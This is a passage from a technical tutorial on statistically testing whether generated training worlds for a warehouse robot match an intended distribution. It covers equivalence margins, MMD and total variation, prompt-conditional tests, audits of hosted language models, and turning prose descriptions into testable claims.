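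Liu and Gandy's simulations show the same pattern. They ran each simulation 100 times at the 5% level. The first set compared bell curves with different means, using 200 draws and margins that corresponded to shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. These runs used the kernel Stein discrepancy, a related distance that needs a formula for P instead of a reference sample. The normal version had more power at every margin, but it approved too often near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version stayed within the 5% level.

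They then tried the MMD versions on images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. P contained only 1s, and Q contained 1s with a growing share of 3s. The normal version again approved too many mixtures beyond the margin, but the bootstrap version did not. The bootstrap version also approved Q nearly every time when Q contained no 3s.

With 100 runs, an observed rate near 5% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The proofs for both versions assume independent worlds and hold only in the limit of large samples. For a few hundred worlds, the bootstrap version is still safer. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) proposes a similar reversed MMD test for models that learn a physical system's long-run behavior.

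### A margin chosen from the data

Liu and Gandy also suggest a way to choose θ when the designer has no figure in mind. She picks a smaller distance θ′ at which the generator should usually pass, and sets

θ = θ′ + η₀.₉₅ + η₀.₈₀,

where η₀.₉₅ and η₀.₈₀ are the values that the sum of the two sampling errors stays below 95% and 80% of the time. By the triangle inequality, any generator within θ′ then has at least an 80% chance of passing. With θ′ = 0, this is the smallest margin for which the argument guarantees a perfect generator 80% power. In their experiments with MMD, the actual power was close to 100%, so the margin was wider than it needed to be.

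This margin is a problem because it depends on the sample size and not on the agent. For the warehouse attribute, the margin is about 6.6 points with 1,100 worlds per sample and about 15 points with 200. With 200 worlds, a generator that halves the share of worlds with a person would count as close enough. With 50, the margin is about 31 points, and even a generator that never produces a person would count as close enough.

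Lakens similarly proposes that psychologists who lack a better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect that their resources let them study. Such a margin reflects what a sample can establish. A designer should calculate it before collecting worlds, and if it is wider than the agent can tolerate, she needs more worlds or a simpler representation.

### Robust tests

A *robust test* also uses a margin, but its null hypothesis is that the distributions are close:

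H₀: D(P, Q) ≤ θ against H₁: D(P, Q) > θ.

Rejection means that the generator is too far from the intended distribution, and trivial differences no longer cause rejections in large samples. A failure to reject is still weak evidence of closeness when there are few worlds. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* proposes such a test and treats a failure to reject as "within tolerance", which is safe only if the test has high power. A robust test suits a designer who already trusts a generator and wants to know if it drifts, but she needs an equivalence test to approve a new one.

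The same paper points out that equal values of MMD do not mean that two pairs of distributions are equally easy to tell apart. In the warehouse, a fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 50% to 40% both give an MMD² of 0.02 with the matching kernel. An ordinary test needs 196 worlds per sample to detect the first fall and about 384 to detect the second. The paper therefore divides MMD² by

4K − s_P − s_Q,

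where K is the largest value of the kernel, and s_P and s_Q are the average similarities of two worlds from P and of two worlds from Q. This gives 0.0080 for the first fall and 0.0067 for the second. On five benchmark datasets, the adjusted distance raised the average power slightly, for example from 92.8% to 95.5% at a margin of 0.3.

Tolerating small differences can require many more worlds. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies procedures that must accept Q when its total variation distance from P is small and reject it when the distance is large. With k kinds of world, testing whether P and Q are exactly equal from samples of each takes a number of worlds that grows as k^(2/3). If the test must also accept distances up to, say, half the rejection threshold, the number grows almost in proportion to k, as k/log k. Twenty yes-or-no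 attributes define about a million kinds of world, for which k^(2/3) is about 10,000 and k/log k is about 72,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the distances. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that allowing a margin in total variation is practical only for a short list of kinds.

### From total variation to return

The advantage of total variation is that it limits how much the agent's return can change. Let R(x) be a policy's average return in world x, and suppose it always lies between a and b. The policy's average returns under P and Q differ by

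V_P − V_Q = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] R(x) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] [R(x) − a].

Subtracting a changes nothing, because the differences P(x) − Q(x) sum to zero. Each R(x) − a lies between 0 and b − a. The sum is therefore largest when R(x) − a equals b − a wherever P(x) exceeds Q(x), and 0 elsewhere. The positive differences add up to the total variation distance, and the same argument works with P and Q exchanged, so

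|V_P − V_Q| ≤ (b − a) × TV(P, Q).

At the blind corner, delays range from 0 to 20 seconds and the distance is 0.10, so no policy's average delay can differ by more than 2 seconds between P and Q. Never slowing down reaches this limit, with an average delay of 4 seconds under P and 2 seconds under Q.

The designer also wants to know how much she loses by training on Q. The returns of π_Q, the best policy for Q, and of the best policy for P can each differ between P and Q by up to (b − a) × TV. On worlds from P, π_Q therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 2(b − a) × TV. Here that bound is 4 seconds, and the actual loss was 1 second.

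The bound needs the distance between full worlds, including how they respond to the agent. The distance between two lists of attributes is enough only if nothing outside those lists affects the return. The bound is also useless when a harmless artefact, such as the flickering shelves, makes the distance 1.

MMD gives a similar bound only under a condition that is hard to check. If the return is c times a function in the unit ball of the kernel's RKHS, the expected return can differ between the two distributions by at most c × MMD, but the designer seldom knows c.

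### Who chooses the margin, and in what units

Drug regulators influence the choice of margin. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) gives the agency's current recommendations. The European regulator, EMA, requires companies to justify their margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and accepts no single rule for all cases. No regulator does this for training worlds, so the designer has to choose the margin. A team that wants its generator approved has a reason to choose a wide one, so it is better for the people responsible for the agent's performance to make the choice before anyone sees the results.

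| Units of the margin | What a pass supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute rates | Each listed attribute is about as common as intended | Misses combinations and unlisted attributes |
| Total variation | Every policy's return changes little, if the representation includes all that matters | Needs many worlds, and counts harmless differences |
| MMD | The averages of all functions the kernel allows are close | Has no direct meaning for the agent |
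| Change in return | The tested policies earn about the same in both samples | Other policies may not |

An MMD margin is hard to interpret because its value depends on the kernel. The designer can give it some meaning by deliberately damaging reference worlds, for example by removing people until a robot trained on them does noticeably worse, and then measuring the MMD between the damaged and original worlds. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* suggests calibrating against such altered data, or against a pair of datasets already known to be close enough. An older generator whose worlds trained a good robot could supply that pair. The kernel must stay the same for calibration and testing. Even then, a different fault with the same MMD could do more harm.

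Setting the margin in units of return avoids this translation. The ShiftGap is also a difference in return, but it has no margin. For a robot that never slows down, a 1-second change in average delay corresponds to a change of 5 percentage points in the share of worlds with a person, so the test again needs about 1,100 worlds per sample.

Even for a simple rate, the form of the margin affects how much data an equivalence test needs. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, studied whether medical models work equally well for two groups of patients. They required the ratio between the groups' rates to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. In one setting, showing this took about 1,200 patients for the share of cases that the model detects but about 11,100 for the share it misses, although the two shares always add up to 100%.

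The same ratios allow between 16% and 25% of warehouses to have a person when applied to the 20% that should have one. When applied to the 80% that should have none, they allow anywhere from almost none to 36% of warehouses to have a person. A margin in percentage points avoids this asymmetry but fails for rare features, since a generator that never produces a feature meant for 2% of worlds would pass with a 5-point margin. Watson and colleagues conclude that the margin should be chosen based on what matters for the application, not borrowed from a rule of thumb.

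The margin can differ by direction. At the blind corner, having too many people doesn't harm the choice of policy, but a share of 15% or below does. If nothing else about the robot's task depends on the share, the designer can drop the upper limit and run only the first of the two one-sided tests, which requires about 790 worlds per sample.

### Passing by copying the reference worlds

A generator could memorise 200 reference worlds and return each once. Every attribute would then have exactly the same share as in the reference set, and MMD would be zero. The agent would still suffer from the lack of variety, as agents did when they partly memorised the reference levels of Garcin and colleagues.

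Comparing the output with fresh reference worlds does not reveal the copying, because the 200 copies are a sample from P and pass as often as a perfect generator's output would. If the designer asks for 2,000 worlds, exact copies will show up as duplicates. To detect near-copies, she can use held-out worlds in a different way.

1. Split the reference sample at random into two equal halves, and let the generator learn from only one.
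2. For each generated world, find the most similar reference world in either half.
3. Compute the share of these matches that come from the half the generator has seen. Without copying, it should be about 50%.
4. Shuffle the labels "seen" and "held out" among the reference worlds many times, and recompute the share to get a p-value.

This finds copying only if the representation preserves what the generator copied. Features from an image network may not reveal that a warehouse with new textures has a copied layout.

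### Passing by tuning the generator to the test

A designer who changes the generator after each failed test and stops at the first pass may have passed by luck. With 50 worlds per sample, a generator that puts a person in 10% of worlds passes an ordinary test 71% of the time. In three attempts with fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once is over 97%. Equivalence tests are harder to pass by luck, but 20 independent attempts with generators exactly at the margin still give a 64% chance of at least one false approval.

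Reusing one reference sample creates another problem, because the designer can end up fitting the generator to that sample's random error. In samples of 200 worlds from the intended distribution, the share containing a person varies around the true 20% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the designer adjusts the generator until its share matches the sample's exactly, the generator's share will be more than 5 points away from 20% about 8% of the time, but a test against that sample will show no difference.

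She can fix this by keeping some reference worlds out of training and tuning and using them for one final test. If the generator fails and she then changes it, those worlds have become part of the tuning, and she needs new ones for the next final test. At a 5-point margin, each final test uses about 1,100 reference worlds.

Testing on fresh worlds does not help if the generator has adapted to the representation used in the test. Suppose she tunes the generator until its lists of objects match, but it also starts to put every pallet across the aisle. The lists will still match those of held-out warehouses. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw a similar side effect when their audits became more realistic but followed their instructions less closely. The final test should therefore include a representation not used in the tuning, such as rollouts of a policy that has to get past the pallets.

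## When the intended distribution is a set of prompts

A designer who uses a prompt-driven generator may have no reference worlds, only a list of prompts. She may also have a weight w(t) for each prompt t, which sets how often to use it. The intended and generated distributions are then

P(x) = Σ w(t) P(x | t) and Q(x) = Σ w(t) Q(x | t),

where P(x | t) is how often world x should follow from prompt t, and Q(x | t) is how often it does. The list supplies the prompts and the weights but not P(x | t). The prompt "a warehouse at night with a forklift" calls for darkness and a forklift, and leaves open whether anyone is in the aisle. The designer cannot fill this gap by running the prompts through the generator and calling the results a reference sample, because every generator would then match P by definition.

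### What the generator adds to a prompt

*CUPID* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2024) presents a tool for examining how an image generator fills such gaps across many images made from one prompt.

1. An object-recognition model lists the objects in each image and separates those the prompt mentions from those it doesn't.
2. The tool describes each object's appearance by a list of numbers, which can capture a style or shape that is hard to put into words.
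3. It estimates how densely these descriptions cluster, so a user can see which versions of an object are typical and which are rare.
4. It measures how strongly the appearance of one object depends on that of another, using the *pointwise mutual information*, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]. This is zero when a and b occur together as often as they would by chance.

A user can check whether the images follow the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call *verification*, or look at what the generator added, which they call *discovery*. In one example, the prompt asked for a living room with a green couch and did not mention a carpet, but in some images the carpet was green and the couch was not. A designer who checked only the couches would have found the error but missed that the carpet was green instead.

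Newer work quantifies the gaps. *GRADE* (2024) takes prompts that leave an attribute open, such as the shape of a cookie, and records how often each value appears. Its score is the entropy of these shares divided by the largest possible entropy, so 1 means all values are equally common. The score measures variety, not how closely the generator matches P. If 20% of warehouses should have a person, a generator that matches P scores 0.72. A generator that puts a person in 80% of them also scores 0.72, and one that puts a person in half of them scores the maximum of 1.

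*DIMCIM* (2025) compares "coarse" prompts, which name only a concept, with "dense" prompts, which also name an attribute. The comparison distinguishes a generator that cannot produce something from one that can but rarely does unless asked. If a warehouse generator reliably adds people on request but almost never otherwise, the designer can mention a person in 20% of her prompts. She should then check the other attributes again because, as in the green couch example, a stated detail can affect the rest of the scene.

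She could find the gaps using a step from *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), in which a language model writes image prompts and lists the attributes each one leaves open.

Some systems expand a short prompt before generating anything, which can remove variety. The pipeline in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instructs a language model to fill in missing details with "the most likely choice". This is sensible for someone who wants one picture, but it would be a mistake for a training set. The most likely warehouse aisle is empty, so if 20% of the intended worlds contain a person, none of the generated worlds would.

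### Pooled worlds and worlds by prompt

Suppose the designer has two equally weighted prompts. Prompt A describes a warehouse during the day shift, and 40% of its worlds should have a person in the aisle. Prompt B describes the same warehouse locked for the night, and none of its worlds should have one. The generator puts a person in the aisle in 20% of the worlds from each prompt.

| | Intended share with a person | Generated share | Total variation distance |
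|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Prompt B | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Both, pooled | 20% | 20% | 0 |

A *pooled* test throws all the worlds together and compares the two samples. It cannot detect this fault with any number of worlds. A test on prompt and world together can, because the distance between the joint distributions is the weighted average of the distances for the separate prompts,

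Σ w(t) × TV(P(· | t), Q(· | t)) = 0.20.

The pooled distance is never larger than this average, and it is smaller whenever errors on different prompts cancel. A test would need about 80 worlds from each source to detect the error on prompt A with 80% power, and about 40 to detect the error on prompt B.

The fault matters if the robot can tell day from night. At the blind corner, a robot trained on the generated worlds meets a person 20% of the time both day and night, so it learns to slow down every time and loses 3 seconds per corner. The best policy for P slows down only by day and loses 1.5 seconds on average.

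Pooling can also produce a false alarm. If the generator were right for both prompts but the designer drew 70% of its worlds from prompt A, 28% of them would have a person. A pooled test could then reject, and so could a test on prompt and world together. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns generally that such tests may reject only because the inputs differ. The simplest protection is to take the same number of worlds from each prompt in both samples and shuffle the labels only within prompts.

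That requires several worlds per prompt from both sources. If the reference worlds are real warehouses, each with its own caption, each prompt has only one reference world. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) handles this case by comparing worlds whose prompts are close to each other. The result depends on how the designer measures closeness between prompts and between worlds.

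### Model Equality Testing

The best-developed tests of this kind come from checks on language models. Many companies host copies of models whose weights are public, and a host may change a copy without telling its users, for instance by storing the weights with fewer bits to save money (*quantisation*). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether a hosted copy gives the same distribution of answers as the released weights. They fixed a set of prompts, sampled answers to each from both sources, and averaged MMD over the prompts:

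D = Σ w(t) × MMD²(P(· | t), Q(· | t)).

With the matching kernel, the MMD² for each of the two warehouse prompts is 2 × 0.20² = 0.08, so D is 0.08, while the pooled MMD² is zero.

Gao and colleagues obtain the average by using a kernel on prompt-answer pairs that is zero whenever the prompts differ. With equal weights, this kernel gives D divided by the number of prompts, and the constant does not affect the test. With unequal weights, each prompt's MMD² is multiplied by the square of its weight, so a prompt with half the weight of another counts a quarter as much. Computing MMD² separately for each prompt and then taking the weighted average avoids this.

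The remaining choice is a kernel for text. The matching kernel is the strictest option, but long answers almost never repeat, so small samples contain almost no matches. A kernel that counts every shared substring can detect any difference given enough data, but it is slow. The *Hamming* kernel, which worked best, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), but it is not characteristic. If one model writes "red car" or "blue van" with equal probability and another writes "red van" or "blue car", the words at each position have the same distribution, and the Hamming MMD is zero.

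In the main experiment, models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues compared five models with altered copies that were either quantised or carried a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%.

Results varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter models every time, but it detected an 8-bit copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time. Power also depended on the prompts. In one comparison, the test detected a 4-bit copy 49% of the time with 25 English passages and 100% of the time with 25 French ones. The test can therefore miss a difference between two generators if the prompt set leaves out the inputs where they differ.

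The researchers then tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a copy only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, since users commonly accept either. Eleven copies differed from both. One company's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the released weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. On coding prompts, the distance between two copies explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed, so distance is at best a rough guide to harm.

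### What later audits found

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the hosted model for one answer per prompt and the reference model for a hundred. They score each answer by how predictable its words are to the reference model, then rank the hosted answer among the hundred reference answers to the same prompt. Like the uniform version of the conformal classifier test, their test checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. With 100 answers from the hosted model, it usually had more power than MMD, which used ten answers to each of ten prompts.

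The rank test can lose power when errors on different prompts go in opposite directions. If the score were whether a person is present, the average rank in the warehouse example would be 0.40 for prompt A and 0.60 for prompt B, but 0.50 overall. The ranks would still be slightly uneven, but detecting this would take many prompts.

When Zhu and colleagues tested real providers, the two methods mostly agreed. The exception was a hosted Mistral model, which the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test rejected 19% of the time. The provider had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place and threw off the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test rejected 21% of the time. An offset between two simulators' coordinates could cause the same false alarm.

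*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the MMD test is weak against subtle changes. Its power stayed below 20% for 8-bit copies of smaller models, and it fell for larger ones when only some of the answers came from the altered copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the MMD test had an AUC of 0.670 on deliberately small changes, such as a few steps of extra training, while a test that used the model's probabilities for the first word had an AUC of 0.915. The researchers monitored 189 hosted models with the second test for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

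When a host doesn't reveal probabilities, well-chosen prompts can partly make up for it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied, because a tiny change to the model can then reverse their order. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, one of which the provider's change log confirmed. Such prompts are good for detecting that a model has changed, but they give little information about how large the change is on the prompts users care about.

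*AgentProv* (2026) may be the most relevant of these audits for agents. Hosts often add their own instructions to a user's prompt, which changes the wording of the answers and causes text-based tests to wrongly flag honest hosts. *AgentProv* instead puts the model in fixed situations, records which tool it calls, and applies an MMD test to those choices.

### The same test for worlds

To use this design on worlds, the designer needs a *reference generator*, a second source that she trusts to turn each prompt into the right distribution of worlds. It might be a slow, accurate simulator that she wants to replace with a faster one, or a generator's earlier version, whose worlds were used to train a good robot. Language models can also write reference worlds, if she has grounds to trust them. The test has five steps.

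1. Fix the prompts and their weights before looking at any worlds.
2. Make the same number of worlds from each prompt with both generators, using a new random seed for each world.
3. Describe all the worlds by the same procedure, for example by lists of objects or by rollouts of a fixed policy.
4. Compute MMD² for each prompt, and average the results using the weights.
5. Run the usual permutation test on this average, shuffling the labels only within prompts.

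The Hamming kernel is a poor choice here because two identical warehouses whose objects are listed in different orders would hardly match. A kernel on attributes or embeddings avoids this.

The test only compares the new generator with the reference generator, so if both leave out people at night, it will find no difference there. It also covers only the prompts in the set. If these are a random sample of the prompts the designer will use in training, she can estimate the average gap over all the training prompts, with some uncertainty from the sampling.

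The reference generator must also stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a September 2025 audit of hosted language models that its researchers repeated a year later, when only one of the original models was still available under its old name. A designer who relies on a hosted generator should save a large sample of its worlds for every prompt, or choose a reference generator that she can run herself. Extra reference worlds don't make the test worse, but Gao and colleagues found that they raise its power only slightly when the other sample stays small.

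If the designer can run both generators with the same random seeds, a much more sensitive comparison may be possible. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reruns a language model with the seed the host claims to have used and compares the output with the host's, token by token. With an honest host, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The method detects 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The designer could use it to check that moving a generator to new hardware has not changed its worlds. It would not work for comparing two different generators, because the same seed would produce unrelated worlds.

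### Finding the prompts on which two generators disagree

A rejection shows that the generators differ on some prompts. With only a few worlds per prompt, the MMD² values for individual prompts are too noisy to show which ones. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) combines evidence from similar prompts, so one output per prompt can be enough.

They describe each prompt and each output by a list of features, and multiply every prompt feature by every output feature. Call the resulting list φ. For each generator they compute the matrix C, the average of φφᵀ over its outputs, and take the difference

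Λ = C₁ − η C₂,

where η is a positive number, usually thought of as 1. An eigenvector v of this matrix, scaled to length 1, is a pattern of prompt and output features. Its eigenvalue λ shows how much more strongly the pattern appears in the first generator's outputs,

λ = average₁ (v · φ)² − η × average₂ (v · φ)².

The patterns with the largest eigenvalues describe the main disagreements, and the outputs that score highest on a pattern show which prompts are involved. In the warehouse example, with one feature for each prompt and one each for "person" and "no person", the eigenvalues are the four differences in joint shares: +0.10 for day with a person and night without, and −0.10 for day without a person and night with one.

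Among thousands of differently worded prompts, ones like "locked for the night" and "closed after hours" have similar features, so their differences add up even if each prompt appears only once. The time for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of outputs. Lotfian and colleagues therefore randomly compress φ to a shorter list of r numbers, so that for a fixed r the time grows only linearly with the number of outputs.

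In one example, the language models Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 answered trivia questions. One pattern was questions about which actor played a part. Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four questions shown, while Gemma 3 named a different actor each time. Another pattern was questions about American presidents, to which Qwen 3 mostly answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt". Gemma 3's four actors were also wrong, so a disagreement does not show which generator to fix.

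*PromptSplit* requires both generators to receive the same distribution of prompts. It does not provide a p-value, so the designer should test any pattern it finds on new worlds generated from the same kind of prompts.

### More prompts or more worlds per prompt

Suppose the designer can sample at most 400 worlds from each generator. If she only wants to estimate the overall share of worlds that contain a person, she should use as many prompts as possible, because worlds from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. But the per-prompt test can never reject if each generator produces only one world per prompt, because swapping the two worlds' labels leaves every prompt's squared difference unchanged.

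The table gives the approximate power of the per-prompt test on a single attribute under two kinds of fault. In the first, half the prompts behave like prompt A and half like prompt B. In the second, 90% of the prompts correctly produce a person 20% of the time, and the other 10% should never produce a person but do so half the time.

| Prompts × worlds per prompt | Every prompt wrong by 20 points | One prompt in ten badly wrong |
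|---|---|---|
| 200 × 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 40 × 10 | 98% | 75% |
| 20 × 20 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 × 80 | 99% | 45% |

Two worlds per prompt are too few to measure any prompt's distribution. Five prompts are too few to detect the second fault, because 59% of sets of five contain no faulty prompt. Between 10 and 20 worlds per prompt works well for both faults, which is close to what Gao and colleagues used. They found that power rises with the number of prompts when the number of answers per prompt is fixed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected changes better with five prompts sampled ten times each than with one prompt sampled fifty times.

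Research on human ratings involves the same trade-off between rating more items and collecting more ratings of each, and its results seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares one rating per item with two and recommends rating more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results for the same total number of ratings. The results may differ partly because the studies measure different things. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), measures that depend on the whole distribution of ratings needed 40 to 100 ratings per item on two of the datasets, though they reached significance with fewer ratings in total.

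A small pilot can show whether to add prompts or worlds per prompt for a particular generator. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a 30-question pilot for a language-model benchmark and found that most of the variance came from differences between questions. The researchers therefore added more questions first and only then tried more wordings of each, which roughly halved the error. The warehouse designer could begin with 20 prompts and ten worlds per prompt from each generator. If the gaps vary widely from prompt to prompt, she should add prompts. If they are similar but too noisy to measure, she should add worlds to the prompts she has. She should leave the pilot worlds out of the final test.

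## Turning a prose description into claims that can be tested

A designer with no reference worlds and no reference generator may have only a description, such as this one:

> Aisles are at least 2 metres wide, and there is always a clear route to the loading bay. One world in five has a person in the aisle, and people are as common in dim light as in bright light. Half the worlds take place during the day shift, 30% in the evening and 20% at night. The shelves are usually full.

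She can split the paragraph into claims and check most of them on generated worlds alone.

| Kind of content | In this description | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What must or must not occur | Aisle width, clear route | Look for violations |
| How often things occur | People, shifts, full shelves | Exact binomial or chi-square test |
| What goes with what | People and light | Independence test |
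| What is left unsaid | How often the light is dim, how many pallets there are, whether people step aside | No test until the designer decides |

As before, she should take one world per prompt or floor plan and correct for the number of tests.

### What must or must not occur

One confirmed world with a blocked route refutes "a clear route always exists". No sample can prove the claim, but a sample without violations limits how common they can be. If n worlds contain none, the designer can be 95% confident that the true share of violations is at most

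1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean worlds the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

If a program can check the requirement, for example by searching for a path to the loading bay, she can check every world and discard the failures. Discarding worlds changes how often other features appear. Cluttered worlds are more likely to have a blocked route, so the filtered set is less cluttered. She should therefore test the remaining claims after filtering.

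### How often things occur

The *exact binomial test* checks a stated rate by adding up the probabilities of all counts at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming the stated rate is true. If 20% of worlds should have a person, about 22 of 108 worlds should have one. At the 5% level, the test rejects the stated rate if 13 or fewer do, or 31 or more. A generator that puts a person in only 10% of its worlds fails this test about 80% of the time. A comparison with a reference sample needed 196 worlds from each source for the same power, because the reference sample adds its own random error.

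To show instead that the rate is within 5 percentage points of 20%, an equivalence test needs about 550 generated worlds. That is half the number it needed in each sample when P was also represented by a sample.

When a claim gives shares for several categories, the *chi-square test* compares the observed counts O with the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

In 200 worlds, the description implies 100 in the day shift, 60 in the evening and 40 at night. If the generator makes 120, 50 and 30, then χ² = 4.0 + 1.7 + 2.5 = 8.2. With three categories, a value at least this large has a probability of about 1.7% if the stated shares are right, so the test rejects those shares. The usual threshold for χ² is unreliable when some expected counts are below about five. In that case, the tester can simulate many samples from the stated shares and count how often χ² is at least as large as the observed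 value.

### What goes with what

If 20% of worlds have a person and 50% have dim light, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 20%. The sentence about people and light sets that share at 10%, so a test needs no reference worlds to detect the generator that never puts people in dim light.

Suppose the designer looks at 40 generated worlds, 20 dim and 20 bright, and finds eight people, all in bright light. *Fisher's exact test* asks how often chance would put all eight in the same kind of light if light made no difference. The answer is 0.3%, so she can reject independence. (With larger counts, a chi-square test of independence gives nearly the same result.)

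Showing that people are about equally common in dim and bright worlds requires an equivalence test, with about 1,100 worlds of each kind for a margin of 5 percentage points.

### What the description leaves unsaid

A generator that reuses a single floor plan with different people and lighting could satisfy every claim in the description. The claims therefore define a set of acceptable distributions rather than a single P, and training on some of them would produce a poor robot.

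Generators built on language models often fill gaps this way. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, without specifying a name. The model named most of them Elara.

The designer should therefore list what the description omits and decide whether each omission matters. She may not care about the colour of the floor, but she probably cares about variety in floor plans and can add a claim such as "no floor plan accounts for more than 2% of worlds". It is harder to notice that the description omits whether people step aside for the robot, since a description of a place seldom mentions how anything in it responds.

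### From "usually" to a range

Before anyone can test the claim "the shelves are usually full", the designer has to decide when a world's shelves count as full, and then what share of worlds must have full shelves for "usually" to be true.

The first decision may be the harder one, because a description such as "varied layouts" doesn't say what makes two layouts similar. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. All of them worked with many outputs and talked about the "distribution" or "diversity" of texts, but they had no shared way of defining either term. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if every one of them is about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The interviewees cared about properties with statistical counterparts, such as the typical output, the spread and the outliers. They judged these by reading,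 and the number of outputs they needed ranged from a handful to hundreds.

For the second decision, suppose she takes "usually" to mean 70% to 95% of worlds. The test compares the observed share with the nearer end of that range. If 60 of 100 generated worlds have full shelves, the generator fails, because a true rate of 70% would produce 60 or fewer about 2% of the time. If she had taken "usually" to mean 55% to 80%, that generator would have passed, and one with 90 would have failed.

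The verdict depends on a number that the description doesn't give. A language model can propose a range, but the designer has to approve it, because the range becomes part of the definition of P. She should approve it before seeing any results, for the same reason she fixes an equivalence margin in advance. If she finds percentages hard to judge, she could look at sets of 20 worlds in which 12, 16 or 19 have full shelves and say which sets match what she meant.

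### From a text to questions about an image

Someone or something has to record whether each of several hundred worlds has a person in the aisle. If the world is a program, the designer can often read this from its state. If it is a video, she needs a *labeller*, a person or model that watches it and records the answer.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, automated both the questions and the answers for images made from text.

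1. A language model, GPT-3, picks out the elements of the text. From "a photo of three dogs" it takes "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It writes two questions for each element, such as "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?", along with the answers the text implies.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the text alone, and the method drops any question on which the two models disagree.
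4. A third model answers the remaining questions by looking at the image.
5. The image's score is the share of answers that match.

The scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements of how well an image fits its text, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, an earlier embedding-based measure. A current multimodal model can do all these steps by itself.

This kind of score compares one image with one text. It would turn "one world in five has a person in the aisle" into the question "Is there a person in the aisle?" with "yes" as the right answer. A generator that put a person in every world would get a perfect score. The designer can keep the question but should drop the expected answer, and instead compare the share of "yes" answers over many worlds with 20%.

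*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares frequencies in pictures of people made with the image generator DALL-E 3. The user states how many pictures should show each value of an attribute, such as gender. After each picture, the system records which value it shows, either by asking the generator or by using a separate classifier, and lowers that value's remaining count by one. When a count reaches zero, the system tells the generator to stop using that value.

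Quotas of this kind could bring the share of warehouses with a person to 20%. But they guarantee that the final counts match the target, at least according to the labels the system used, so a test needs a different labeller. Other attributes can also shift. When Bonna and colleagues asked for a balance of races, the balance of genders improved but skin tones became less diverse.

### Testing a sentence about one image

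In *Hypothesis Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, Xi, Zygalakis and Pereyra (2025) formally test hypotheses written as sentences. They study scenes known only from one noisy or incomplete recording, such as a satellite image that may show deforestation. Their method avoids using the same data to choose and test a hypothesis.

1. Add random noise to the recording in two opposite ways. This gives two noisier recordings whose errors are independent.
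2. Reconstruct an image from the first recording, look at it, and write a null sentence and an alternative.
3. Reconstruct an image from the second recording. Use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space, to score how well the image fits each sentence.
4. Compute E = exp(score of the alternative − score of the null), and reject the null sentence at the 5% level if E is at least 20.

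The threshold of 20 works as it does in the betting test if E averages at most 1 when the null sentence is true. CLIP's scores may not meet this condition, so the researchers used a small calibration set to rescale them.

In an experiment with very noisy pictures of flowers, the test rejected a wrong species name 73% of the time and the right one 2% of the time. CLIP, used as an ordinary classifier on the same reconstructions, rejected the wrong name 58% of the time and the right one 1% of the time.

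The null hypothesis concerns a single image, so the method does not test how often something happens across worlds. A designer could apply it to each world separately, but would then be using it as another labeller with its own error rate. The paper also notes that CLIP handles negation badly. To test "no pallet blocks the route", a designer can more safely ask whether a pallet blocks the route and count the worlds where the answer is no.

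### How often automatic labellers are wrong

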